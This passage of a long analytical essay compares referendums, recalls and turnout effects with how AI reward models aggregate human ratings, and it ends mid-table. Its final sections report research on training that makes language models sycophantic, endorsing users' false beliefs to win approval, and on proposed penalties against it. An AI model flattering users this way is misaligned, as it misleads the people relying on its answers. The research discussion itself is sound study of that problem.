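Welp asks whether recall in Peru was "a political weapon for bad losers" or a means of accountability. Losing candidates and their allies were often behind the petitions, and the electoral rules help explain why. A mayor can win a crowded race with 30% of the vote but needs half the valid votes to survive a recall. The defeated candidates may have enough supporters between them to sign the petition and remove the mayor.

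The law also encouraged petitioners to target several officials at once. If voters removed more than a third of a municipal council, new elections were held for the empty seats, which gave candidates who had lost the previous election another chance. In Lima in March 2013, voters narrowly kept the mayor, Susana Villarán, but removed about twenty of the city's councillors. Allies of her predecessor, Luis Castañeda, had backed the recall, and he was elected mayor again the following year.

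These campaigns may also have affected who wanted the job. *Accountability, Political Capture, and Selection into Politics* (Miriam Artiles, Lukas Kleine-Rueschkamp and Gianmarco León-Ciliotta, 2021) compared municipalities that narrowly removed their mayor with others that narrowly kept theirs. Candidates at the next election had less education and less experience in public office in the municipalities that had removed their mayor. Because chance largely determines the outcome of a very close vote, the recall itself probably caused the difference. Well-qualified people may have decided not to seek a job they could lose to a disappointed rival.

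In 2015 Peru's Congress limited recall votes to the third year of a four-year term and abolished the new elections that followed mass removals. Far fewer recalls took place afterwards.

### Whether the threat changes what officials do

Critics of recall argue that the constant risk of removal makes officials favour short-term approval. A new water system, for example, brings roadworks and higher bills now and cleaner water in five years. A mayor who faces recall could be removed during the roadworks, while one who faces voters only at the end of a term has time for some of the benefits to appear.

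Petitioners' control over timing makes this worse. Suppose that an official would lose a vote in one quarter out of 20, and that each quarter is independent of the rest. The chance of losing on one fixed date is 5%. Over the 16 quarters of a four-year term, the chance of at least one losing quarter is

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

Real popularity changes more slowly than this, and a petition takes months, so the true difference is smaller. But opponents who can choose the date will tend to choose one that is bad for the official.

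Defenders reply that recall lets voters act against corruption or negligence without waiting years, and that most attempts fail, which California's record supports. The record is weaker evidence that recall curbs corruption or negligence, because few removals could mean either that officials ignore the threat or that they behave well enough to avoid it.

*Incentive Effects of Recall Elections*, a 2022 study of California judges by Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso, offers more direct evidence. In June 2016 Judge Aaron Persky sentenced a Stanford University student to six months in jail for sexual assault, and critics announced a campaign to recall him. The study found that sentences in several California counties became markedly more severe immediately after the announcement, and its tests suggested that judges were more responsible for the change than prosecutors. Voters did not remove Persky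 until two years later, so the threat of recall was enough to affect sentencing.

This is strong evidence that officials respond to recall campaigns, including those aimed at a colleague. Whether it shows discipline or pandering depends on whether the judges' earlier sentences were too light. However, judges have more reason to avoid leniency than harshness, since a lenient sentence is far more likely to provoke a recall. The study also concerns decisions that judges make in a day, and there is much less evidence on whether recall leads mayors or governors to neglect long-term projects.

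Politicians have also responded by changing the rules. Taiwan's legislators made it harder to petition for a recall as campaigns against them approached, and Peru's Congress restricted recall after years of heavy use. Such changes can correct faults, but they also let officials who can be removed decide how easy it is to remove them.

### Who can use a recall

| Official | Signatures | Rule for removal | Protected time |
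|---|---|---|---|
| California governor | 12% of the last vote for the office | More yes than no | None at the start of a term |
| San Francisco district supervisor | About 20% of the district's registered voters | More yes than no | First six months |
| Taiwanese legislator | 1% of eligible voters, then 10% | More yes than no, with yes votes from 25% of eligible voters | First year |
| Peruvian mayor, 2009–2015 | 25% of registered voters, up to 400,000 | A majority of valid votes, with 50% turnout | First and last years |

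Meeting a signature threshold takes organisation as well as public support. The 1.5 million signatures for Newsom's recall came to only about 7% of California's registered voters, but gathering that many takes a statewide campaign. Engardio's opponents needed a much larger share of voters but fewer than 10,000 signatures, which neighbours can collect in person. To account for this difference, California's general rules for local recalls (*CA Elec Code Section 11221*) require signatures from 30% of voters in places with fewer than 1,000 voters and 10% in places with at least 100,000. Even so, 30% of 900 voters is only 270 people, so the higher percentage gives officials in a small town little protection against a determined losing candidate.

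Turnout minimums guard against removal by a small group, but they can give an official's supporters a reason to stay home. Under Taiwan's old 50% turnout rule, a legislator's supporters could defeat a recall by not voting, even if almost every ballot cast was for removal. Requiring yes votes from 25% of registered voters instead removes most of this advantage, because opponents of the recall don't make that target harder to reach by staying home. Engardio's recall would have met the target, with yes votes from about 27% of the district's registered voters. In Peru, where voting is compulsory, a 50% turnout rule was a much weaker obstacle.

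Grace periods mainly affect losing candidates, who have the most to gain from an immediate rerun. California generally protects local officials from recall during their first 90 days and last six months in office, and for six months after they survive a recall, according to the California Secretary of State's *Procedures for Recalling State and Local Officials* (2024). Ninety days is too short for most policies to show results. Taiwan gives officials a year, but campaigners there filed their petitions within days of the period ending in February 2025. Peru's later rule allows a vote only in the third year, which makes a recall much like a scheduled mid-term election and leaves petitioners little control over timing.

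Protests led OpenAI to bring back its GPT-4o model. If users can force such rollbacks on demand, developers will probably avoid changes that people dislike at first, even when those changes would serve users better later. Requiring a waiting period and support from a broad sample of users should weaken that pressure, but a low threshold for rollbacks without either would give small, organised groups the most influence.

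## Experiments and natural experiments on voters

Switzerland, California, Taiwan and Peru differ in too many ways for a comparison of their records to isolate the effect of frequent voting. Researchers can get closer with natural experiments, in which similar voters face different conditions for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as a quirk of the electoral calendar or a court ruling. In a few cases they have also run true experiments, randomly assigning who receives a leaflet or reads a particular question.

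### Whether frequent elections keep people at home

The German state of Hesse holds each federal, state and European election on a single day statewide, but its 26 districts and 426 municipalities elect their district administrators and mayors on their own dates. A federal election may therefore come a few weeks after a mayoral election in one town and two years after one in another. Garmann (2017), in *Election frequency, choice fatigue, and voter turnout*, used these differences to measure voter fatigue. He found that turnout fell when two elections came close together, and fell more in elections that voters considered less important. He found no effect in federal elections, which matter most to voters.

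Kostelka, Krejcova and colleagues (2023) reanalysed Garmann's data in *Election Frequency and Voter Turnout*. Garmann had assumed that each extra day since the last vote made the same difference to turnout. Kostelka and colleagues tested only whether there had been a local election in the previous 100 days, and found that one lowered federal turnout by 0.43 percentage points, or 0.88 once they added the 2013 election. They chose this test after Garmann's had found nothing, and only 6% of their observations had such a recent local election. But a measure that lets the effect fade gradually gave a similar result, so the finding does not depend on the 100-day limit.

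Britain's early general election of June 2017 provided another test, because parts of England had held local elections five weeks earlier. The appendices to the paper show that turnout rose by 3.7 points from 2015 in the 216 English constituencies without local elections, and by 2.4 points in the 317 with them. The constituencies with local elections were more rural and had voted more heavily for Brexit. Adjusting for these differences reduces the gap from 1.3 points to about half a point.

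The same researchers also studied 320 parliamentary elections in 22 European countries. They gave each country a score for how much voting it had recently done, in which an earlier vote open to the whole electorate counts for

e^(−years since the vote)

In the score, a vote held yesterday counts for almost 1, and one held a year ago counts for 0.37. Turnout was about 2.9 percentage points lower for each extra point on the score.

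Switzerland is not among the 22 countries, but the formula gives a rough estimate for it. A country with four evenly spaced voting days a year would score about 3.5, compared with an average of 0.7 in the data. Its predicted turnout would be about eight points below that of an average country. Average turnout in the data was 75%, and Switzerland's was 46.7% at its 2023 parliamentary election, so frequent voting would explain less than a third of the difference. This estimate goes slightly beyond the range of the data, where the highest score was 3.3.

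One reason for the effect may be that people feel less obliged to vote when they have voted recently. Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, asked 12,221 people in five countries about a fictional regular voter called Peter, who missed a parliamentary election because he was busy at work. Each respondent was randomly assigned a version in which Peter had already voted in zero, one or three other elections that year. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the acceptability of his absence at 4.5 on average when there had been no other elections, and about 0.4 higher when there had been three. People who saw voting as a duty disapproved more of Peter's absence, but earlier elections softened their view as much as they softened other people's.

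This was a small change in what people thought of somebody else, Peter, and it is only indirect evidence of whether they would stay at home themselves. Kostelka argues that the experiment probably understates the effect, since people tend to excuse themselves more readily than they excuse others.

Frequent elections may also make it harder for parties to bring out occasional voters. In survey data on about 75,000 people, Kostelka and colleagues found that contact from a party was associated with a higher chance of voting, but this link weakened by almost half as the frequency score rose from 0 to 1. The estimate is imprecise, and contact data were missing for more than half of the respondents. If it is right, frequent elections give more weight to people who vote without prompting.

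### Tired voters on a long ballot

Californians avoid some of this fatigue by deciding many questions on one day, but their ballots are long. State propositions come after the contests for local office, and the number of local contests varies by neighbourhood. Two voters in the same county can therefore find the same proposition at very different points on the ballot, one of them after choosing members of several school and water boards.

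Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, used this variation in San Diego County to study choice fatigue, the tendency to decide less carefully after making many decisions. Voters who had faced more contests were more likely to skip a question or take a shortcut, such as voting for the status quo or picking the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, abstentions would have fallen by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

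In an earlier version by Nicholson (2011), based on precinct results from 1992 to 2006, moving a proposition ten places down the ballot added about 1.3 percentage points to the no vote and 0.7 points to abstentions. If everyone voted on a proposition and it would pass by 51.5% to 48.5%, then ten places further down it would get 49.5% yes and 49.8% no, and fail. Eight of the 124 statewide propositions in the data had margins small enough for the increase in no votes to change the result.

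The comparison is convincing because the proposition and the campaign are the same for every voter. Extending the San Diego finding to statewide results is weaker, because it assumes that voters elsewhere in California tire in the same way. Voting no out of fatigue is also not always a mistake, since someone who has stopped reading may be wise to leave the law unchanged.

Swiss evidence is more reassuring. The economist Alois Stutzer and his co-authors found that voters knew most about federal proposals when nothing else was on the ballot, and less when there were also many cantonal proposals. Across other outcomes, they found no consistent sign that more proposals made decisions worse. Over the longer term, people who faced more federal proposals tended to feel more politically influential and more satisfied with democracy. Swiss ballots are much shorter than Californian ones, so both results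 could be correct.

The other questions on a ballot can matter more than its length. *Voter turnout and selective abstention in concurrent votes* (2025) reports that an important question brings in people who then vote on the less important ones too, and that this explains who skips a question much better than the question's position on the ballot does. Holding votes on the same day rather than spreading them out therefore raises turnout on minor questions but leaves voters with less attention for each.

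A chatbot user who tires of giving feedback usually does nothing. Meta's method of training on heart reactions counted doing nothing as disapproval, so fatigue would have lowered recorded approval even for responses that users liked. This would do little harm if it affected all responses equally, but if people tire more during long technical conversations than during short friendly ones, the model could wrongly learn that users prefer the friendly ones.

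### What organised groups gain from a quiet election

Many American school districts elect their boards on a day when nothing else is on the ballot. Turnout is low, but teachers have a strong interest in the result and vote anyway. If a teachers' union can count on 600 votes, its candidate needs 47% of the other votes to win when 10,000 people vote, but only 29% when 2,000 do.

Anzia (2011), in *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, tested whether this advantage affects policy. She found that districts with separate school board elections paid experienced teachers over 3% more than districts that voted on the same day as state or national elections. But the two groups of districts may differ in other ways. For instance, unions that were already strong may have helped keep the elections separate.

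A 2006 Texas law removed much of this doubt by forcing about one in five school districts to move their board elections to national election day. These districts then gave teachers smaller pay rises than comparable districts that did not have to move. The timing of an election can therefore change policy even when the candidates, the union and the local economy stay much the same.

This is the best causal evidence for low-turnout capture, but it has limits. Many residents may be happy to pay teachers more, so a pay difference of a few percent does not show that the majority wanted something else. These elections also choose officials, who then bargain with the union in private, whereas on a ballot question a small group also has to win the argument in public.

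### Compelling people to vote in Vaud

From 1925 to 1948, the Swiss canton of Vaud fined citizens who did not vote. In *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation*, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2018) estimate that the fines raised turnout in federal referendums by 30 percentage points. The effect disappeared soon after the canton abolished the fines, so two decades of compulsory voting had not given people a lasting habit of voting.

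In an earlier paper, *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?* (2016), the three researchers compared Vaud, where voting was compulsory, with similar districts where it was voluntary. They found that compulsion raised support for left-wing positions by up to 20 points. They argue that it led poorer citizens to vote, and that these citizens had more to gain from left-wing policies.

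An effect as large as 20 points should be treated with caution. Suppose that turnout was 55% without compulsion and 85% with it, so that 30 of every 85 voters were new. If the other 55 voted as before, the result would change by

30/85 × (yes share among new voters − yes share among the others)

For this to equal 20 points, the two groups would have to differ by 57 points, as they would if 35% of regular voters and 92% of new voters backed a proposal. A few proposals on income or social insurance may have divided rich and poor that sharply, but most probably did not. Compulsion may also have changed how parties campaigned, and so how regular voters voted.

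Postal voting raised Swiss turnout more gently. Cantons introduced it at different times, so researchers can compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Luechinger, Rosinger and Stutzer estimated in 2007 that it added about four percentage points to turnout. *The Effects of Voting Costs on the Democratic Process and Public Finances* (Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer, 2015) found that with postal voting, voters were on average less educated and knew less about politics, and cantons had lower welfare spending and lower business taxes.

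Higher turnout therefore went with more support for the left in Vaud, but with policies closer to the right after cantons introduced postal voting. Hodler and colleagues explain their result with a model in which campaigns sway less informed voters more easily, so making it easier to vote can increase the influence of groups that pay for campaigns. That would count against the view that high turnout cures capture. But cantonal budgets depend on many things besides turnout, and any effect of postal ballots on tax rates is much less direct than the effect of a fine on voting.

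### Why turnout can matter and still seldom change a result

These findings seem to conflict with the Swiss surveys, in which only about 7% of national results went against the majority of the population. The surveys cover 1981 to 1999, when eight points more turnout brought the result about one point closer to what the population wanted. At that rate, a 30-point rise like the one in Vaud would shift the result by about four points, well short of 20.

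Part of the difference probably comes from when the votes took place. In the 1930s income divided Swiss voters more clearly, and a fine for not voting brought poor people to the polls. By the 1990s many of the big votes concerned Europe and immigration, on which poorer citizens often sided with the right. This fits Georg Lutz's finding that non-voters in more recent surveys leaned right. The effect of full turnout therefore depends on the question and on who would otherwise not vote.

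The surveys and the natural experiments also measure different things. Surveys record non-voters' views after a campaign in which parties largely ignored them. Compulsory voting gives parties a reason to address these people, whose views may change as a result.

A shift in votes changes the outcome only if the vote was close. If a proposal loses by 65% to 35%, even a ten-point shift leaves it defeated. Few of the Swiss votes in the surveys were close enough for such a shift to matter, so turnout can affect vote shares in many referendums and still reverse very few of them.

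An AI company that trains on user ratings has less protection from this. A reward model learns from the size of a majority as well as its direction, so a bias of a few points changes the scores even when it would not change which answer won a vote.

### Votes on whether a neighbour may become Swiss

Foreigners who want Swiss citizenship apply to the municipality where they live. Until the early 2000s, some municipalities put each application to a popular vote by secret ballot. Voters first received a leaflet with a short description of every applicant, including where they came from, what they did for a living and how well they had integrated.

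*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) used these leaflets and the results for about 2,400 applicants in 44 municipalities. Country of origin affected the results more than any other characteristic, including language skills, integration and economic credentials. The share of no votes was about 40% higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for otherwise similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe. Because the researchers had the same descriptions as the voters, they could rule out many other explanations for the gap.

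In July 2003 Switzerland's Federal Court ended the practice. The case came from Emmen, near Lucerne, where voters had approved applicants from Italy and rejected those from the former Yugoslavia. The court reasoned that a rejected applicant is entitled to know why, and that voters cannot give reasons in a secret ballot. Many municipalities had to hand the decisions to their elected councils.

*Does direct democracy hurt immigrant minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019) uses the ruling to compare the two methods in about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. It compares changes in naturalisation rates between municipalities that had to switch methods and those that did not. Rates rose by about 60% once politicians made the decisions.

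The councillors did not copy the voters' decisions, even though they faced the same electorate and could be punished at the next election for an unpopular approval. Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that voters could reject a qualified applicant without consequences for themselves, whereas councils had to justify a rejection in writing and might have to defend it in court. A council could not give dislike of people from a particular country as its written reason, although a voter could act on it in the polling booth.

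If this explanation is right, the effect should be largest where prejudice had influenced the results most and where courts were most likely to step in. Hainmueller and Hangartner found that the increase was much larger for more marginalised groups, in places with more xenophobic voters, and in places where judicial review was more prominent.

These patterns do not fully rule out that councillors were also more tolerant or better informed than the average voter. A council can interview an applicant, while most voters saw only a paragraph. The naturalisation rate counts immigrants who became citizens, so it would also rise if more people applied because they expected fairer treatment. The 60% increase therefore does not mean that councils approved 60% more of the same applications. Discouraging qualified people from applying is also harmful, but it is a different harm from rejecting them.

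The study covers decisions about individual members of a minority, most of whom cannot vote, so its results may not apply to votes on taxes or pensions. Recall elections are also votes on one named person, but that person holds public office, can campaign and had to win an election first. In both cases, voters do not have to give a reason that anyone can check.

Ratings of AI responses work this way too. A thumbs-down carries no explanation, so the company cannot tell whether an answer was wrong, unwelcome or written in a dialect the rater dislikes. Requiring a stated reason for each change to a model would give someone a chance to notice bias against a dialect.

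### The wording of the question

An agenda-setter who cannot choose the policy may still control how the ballot describes it. In a survey experiment, researchers showed people different ballot texts for the same measure. The wording changed support enough to affect the outcome of an election, even on contentious questions about individual rights. But the effect was much smaller when people also learned which well-known interest groups had endorsed or opposed the measure.

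California accidentally ran a similar test with real voters in 2010. After a legal dispute, courts ordered changes to the ballot text of Proposition 22, on state and local tax revenue, and Proposition 23, which would have overturned the state's global-warming law. Fresno County failed to make the changes, so its voters read the old text while the rest of the state read the new one. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* uses this mistake to study the effect of wording and concludes that campaigns reduce it. But one county is a small sample, and Fresno is more conservative than California as a whole, so the comparison depends on how well researchers can predict how the county would usually vote.

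Both tests suggest that wording matters most when people have read nothing but the ballot, which is common for minor local measures but rare for a proposition with a $100 million campaign. Chatbot users asked to rate an answer are usually in a similar position, because no campaign has told them what the rating will be used for and no organisation they trust has recommended a response. Replacing "Was this helpful?" with "Do you like this answer?" could well change the results more than a new title changes the vote on a famous proposition.

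### Complicated proposals

Complexity seems to favour the status quo. In *Complex ballot propositions, individual voting behavior, and status quo bias*, Hessami and Resnjanskij (2019) measured the complexity of Swiss proposals from the official booklets sent to voters, and matched this with surveys taken after each vote. They estimate that moving from one of the simplest proposals to one of the most complicated lowers the yes vote by five to six percentage points. Their method accounts for the effect of complexity on who votes.

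This result is less secure than the one from San Diego because nobody assigned complexity at random. Complicated proposals may be less popular for other reasons, such as containing more things to object to. *All or Nothing*, a 2026 preprint, examines that possibility directly. The study randomly varied how it asked people about real ballot measures from the 2022 American midterm elections, to see how views on the separate parts add up to a view of the whole. The parts people disliked weighed more heavily than the parts they liked, most of all on the measure that was most complex and least polarised.

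One way to avoid incoherent bundles is to put linked decisions into a single proposal, so that nobody can approve a benefit and reject the tax that pays for it. But if voters give extra weight to the part they like least, combining decisions will defeat some packages whose parts would each have passed. Agenda-setters can also exploit this by adding an unpopular clause to a proposal they want to fail.

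### A randomised campaign in Oregon

Researchers who study campaign spending usually have to guess what would have happened without the campaign. Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, avoided this problem by running an experiment in Oregon in 2008. A political committee was mailing voters its recommendations on that year's ballot measures, and the researchers randomly selected which precincts would receive them. The experiment involved about 18% of the state's households. Because the mailings were randomized by precinct, the researchers could compare official vote counts instead of relying on survey answers.

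The mail changed how people voted but had no noticeable effect on whether they turned out or completed the ballot. It moved votes towards yes on some measures and towards no on others. This supports later research on California, which found that spending for a measure works as well as spending against it. Rogers and Middleton conclude that the mail probably changed the outcome of two measures.

An organisation with a mailing list can thus decide a state law without buying any television advertising. Whether this counts as capture depends on why people followed the advice. Some may have had no opinion and adopted the committee's, while others may have used its recommendations to find the option that best matched their existing views. We can't distinguish these two groups from vote counts. We also can't learn much from the experiment about what happens when several groups with opposing views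 send guides.

### How large the effects are

The estimates are easier to compare as shifts in the yes vote.

| Change | Shift in the yes vote |
|---|---|
| Eight points more turnout in Swiss votes, 1981–1999 | About 1 point, towards what the population wanted |
| Ten places further down a San Diego ballot | About 1.7 points down in a close vote |
| A very complicated Swiss proposal instead of a very simple one | Between 5 and 6 points down |
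| Compulsory voting in Vaud | Up to 20 points towards the left |

The evidence is strongest for agenda-setting, since a question's position on the ballot and its wording can both change votes. Most of these shifts are too small to matter except in close contests. The causal evidence for low-turnout capture is good in school board elections, where a small group cares about one policy, and weaker in national referendums. The largest and best-identified effect, the 60% rise in naturalisations, does not clearly belong to any of the four hazards. The problem there was that voters could decide about someone else without having to explain themselves.

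None of these studies tests volatility. Fatigue could contribute to it if different people drop out each time, but the voters who remain tend to prefer the status quo, which should make reversals rarer. There is also no direct causal test of incoherent bundles, so the case for that hazard still rests on the mathematics and on episodes such as Vaud's minimum wage.

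## Reward models as voting rules: theory and laboratory tests

A company that trains on ratings ends up with a single model even when raters disagree about which of two responses is better. The standard method resolves these disagreements through the formula used to fit the scores. Engineers adopted this formula to estimate quality from noisy judgments, but it also works as a voting rule.

### The voting rule inside the scores

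The Borda count gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that if a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to unlimited comparisons and each response can have its own score, the scores rank the responses to a prompt exactly as a Borda count would. Mathematicians have known versions of this result for decades, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for language model training.

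The proof uses the condition under which fitting stops. Fitting raises a response's score if the response wins more comparisons than the scores predict and lowers it if the response wins fewer, so it stops when every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Responses with higher average win rates therefore get higher scores, and a response's average win rate is its Borda count on another scale.

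Suppose five raters compare three responses.

| Raters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it would win any series of majority votes. But A has only 6 Borda points, two from each of the first three raters, while B has 7, one from each of those three and two from each of the other two. If the raters compare every pair equally often, B's fitted score is about 0.3 higher than A's. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

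Without C, A beats B by 3 to 2 and scores 0.4 higher. Under strong optimisation, these small gaps produce models that behave in nearly opposite ways. If the original model produced the responses equally often and β is 10, the trained model answers B about 95% of the time when the comparisons include C, and A about 98% of the time when they do not. Whoever chooses the responses to compare is therefore an agenda-setter. A company that changed the selection from week to week could also produce volatility in the strict sense, even if the five raters stayed the same and never changed their opinions.

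C could simply be a clumsier paraphrase of B, since all five raters place it directly below B. Language models produce many near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-duplicates can affect scores even though it is little evidence of what people want. They describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, though somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

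The ranking also depends on how developers prepare the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many reduce the ratings of each pair to a single majority verdict before fitting the scores. The method then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first even when C is included.

B is a defensible winner, since no rater ranks it last. The Borda count tends to favour compromises that most people find acceptable. The usual criticism is that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

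### When no set of scores fits

A reward model puts all responses on one scale, so it cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three raters.

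A simple case shows why. If three raters each rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the chance of a cycle within at least one group is

1 − (17/18)^10 ≈ 44%

With 300 responses it is 99.7%. The true chances are higher, because this counts only some of the possible groups.

Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a complete and consistent ranking, drawn independently of the other raters' rankings. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. A more general version lets some responses be more popular than others, but only within fixed limits. Real raters agree on many comparisons, such as preferring a correct answer to gibberish, so cycles probably occur mostly among responses of similar quality. A cycle somewhere among 300 responses may also do little harm if the model rarely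 produces the responses in that cycle.

When a cycle occurs, the scores don't show it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of raters prefer each of three responses to the next one in the cycle. To match these preferences, the score would have to fall by 0.69 at each of the three steps and still end up where it started, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, which implies that raters split evenly on every pair.

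Dong and colleagues also find that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. A crude model treats similar responses as identical, so it misses some of the cycles among them. In tests on several sets of real preferences, models with an intermediate level of detail often fit best overall.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains the model to produce a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average. In a symmetrical cycle, the model gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that this preserves minority preferences better than training on a reward model. The drawback is that users who ask the same question can get different answers.

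### Scoring responses that nobody has rated

Theorems about elections apply only imperfectly to this kind of training. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory usually assumes every voter can rank every option, whereas any two raters may judge different responses. Also, an election only has to produce a winner, while a reward model has to score responses that do not exist yet.

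As a result, some standards for voting rules no longer make sense. A rule against ties, for example, is of little use when the aim is not to pick one winner. Dai and Fleisig also think dishonest voting is less of a concern when there are so many alternatives. They warn against reading the impossibility theorems as proof that direct public input cannot work, because which properties matter depends on the decision.

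Because a reward model must score new responses, it can also reverse a unanimous preference, which no standard voting rule allows. The Borda count, for example, always ranks one option above another if every voter prefers it. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this reversal can happen with a simple reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that it can also happen with more flexible ones, including small neural networks.

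One of their examples has only one rater, who cares a tenth as much about detail as about accuracy. Response 1 has one unit more detail than response 2. Response 3 has 0.01 units more accuracy and 0.01 units less detail than response 2, so the rater prefers 3 to 2. But if the total size of the reward model's weights is capped, fitting puts nearly all the weight on detail, because the responses differ most in detail. The fitted model then ranks 3 below 2.

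With several raters, disagreement can have the same effect as a cap, since large weights increase the model's loss when raters contradict each other. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under idealised conditions, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all kinds of difference evenly. Failures to respect unanimous preferences are probably rare in practice, but they strengthen the case for choosing comparisons deliberately instead of using whatever users happen to rate.

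### Voting issue by issue through a model's effects

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a model's effects on people. It summarises all of the model's choices as a list of numbers, called the model's impact. Each number measures how far those choices promote a feature, such as brevity. A person's benefit from the model is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by how much that person cares about the feature. Finding the model that does the most good overall, or the most good without harming anyone beyond a set limit, then becomes a standard optimisation problem.

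One method Wojtowicz and colleagues study is voting by issues. Each choice the model might face is a separate issue, and people's votes decide it regardless of how strongly they feel or what happens on other issues. The researchers prove that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule.

A model trained on pooled ratings has the same total effect on each person as a model that picks a rater at random for every question and follows that rater's choice. This follows from the same balancing condition as in the Borda theorem. If raters always choose the response they prefer, picking raters this way is a form of voting by issues. When they sometimes choose inconsistently, the protection against misreporting is only approximate.

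Pooled ratings therefore share a weakness of separate referendums. If a model followed a randomly chosen rater on each of the three local projects from the discussion of voting theory, it would approve each one two-thirds of the time, and everybody would be worse off than if it had tossed a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues show more generally that the losses can be extremely large when a few people care intensely about something and most lean slightly the other way.

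Such extreme conflicts did not appear in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, traffic dilemmas and chatbot responses. However, both pooled ratings and the model that maximised total benefit would have left some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot responses worse off than random choices would. Setting a minimum benefit for everyone removed these harms but lowered the average benefit.

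All of this assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that developers know which questions people will ask. The chatbot analysis used 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

### Who supplies the ratings

If a model behaves like a randomly chosen rater, people who rate more often have more influence. Suppose that 5% of users rate 20 times as often as everybody else. Their share of all ratings is

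(0.05 × 20) / (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 51%

Suppose 5% of users submit slightly more than half of all ratings, and 70% of these frequent raters like a chatty style, compared with 40% of other users. Only 41.5% of all users like the style, but about 55% of ratings favour it. A minority would have captured the result, as can happen in a low-turnout vote, even though every user had rated something. Swiss citizens who vote every time have nothing like this power, because they still cast only one ballot on each question.

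A company could limit how many ratings it counts per person, or give frequent raters less weight. Halpern and colleagues argue that counting only one comparison per person would go too far, because it would make an indifferent population look the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. They cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish the two populations under certain conditions. Neither remedy would account for the preferences of people who never rate anything.

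Researchers have also shown that a few users' ratings can shift a model's behaviour for everyone.

### How training amplifies sycophancy

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can cause problems if most of them share a bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how a slight preference for agreement can make a model much more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed.

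Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the original model agrees 30% of the time. If raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time, agreeing responses score 0.2 higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). The model then agrees 34% of the time if β is 1 and 76% if β is 10. A model that never agreed before training would not change, because training in this idealised form only makes existing responses more or less common.

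The average score does not always predict whether training will make a model more or less sycophantic. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses score 0.1 below corrections, but the tenth is charming enough to score 0.5 above them. Agreement then scores lower on average, and light training with β at 1 makes the model very slightly less sycophantic. With β at 10, the charming responses become much more common, and the model agrees about 87% of the time. A cautious first update could therefore pass a sycophancy test that a stronger update trained on the same ratings would fail.

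To test the mechanism, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions but rarer on the majority, where the reward models favoured the correction. Preference training can thus also reduce sycophancy.

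As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement at the original model's rate, which in the simple Sydney example means 0.2. They prove that this is the smallest change to the result of training that keeps sycophancy from increasing.

The correction does not reduce sycophancy already present in the original model. It also requires reliable ways to detect agreement and identify false beliefs, which is hardest for the personal and political questions where flattery may matter most. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

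### What people reward

The theory explains how a bias towards agreement would spread, but only experiments can show whether people have one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either supported the narrator or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

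| Outcome, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Written dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they (or the narrator) were right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

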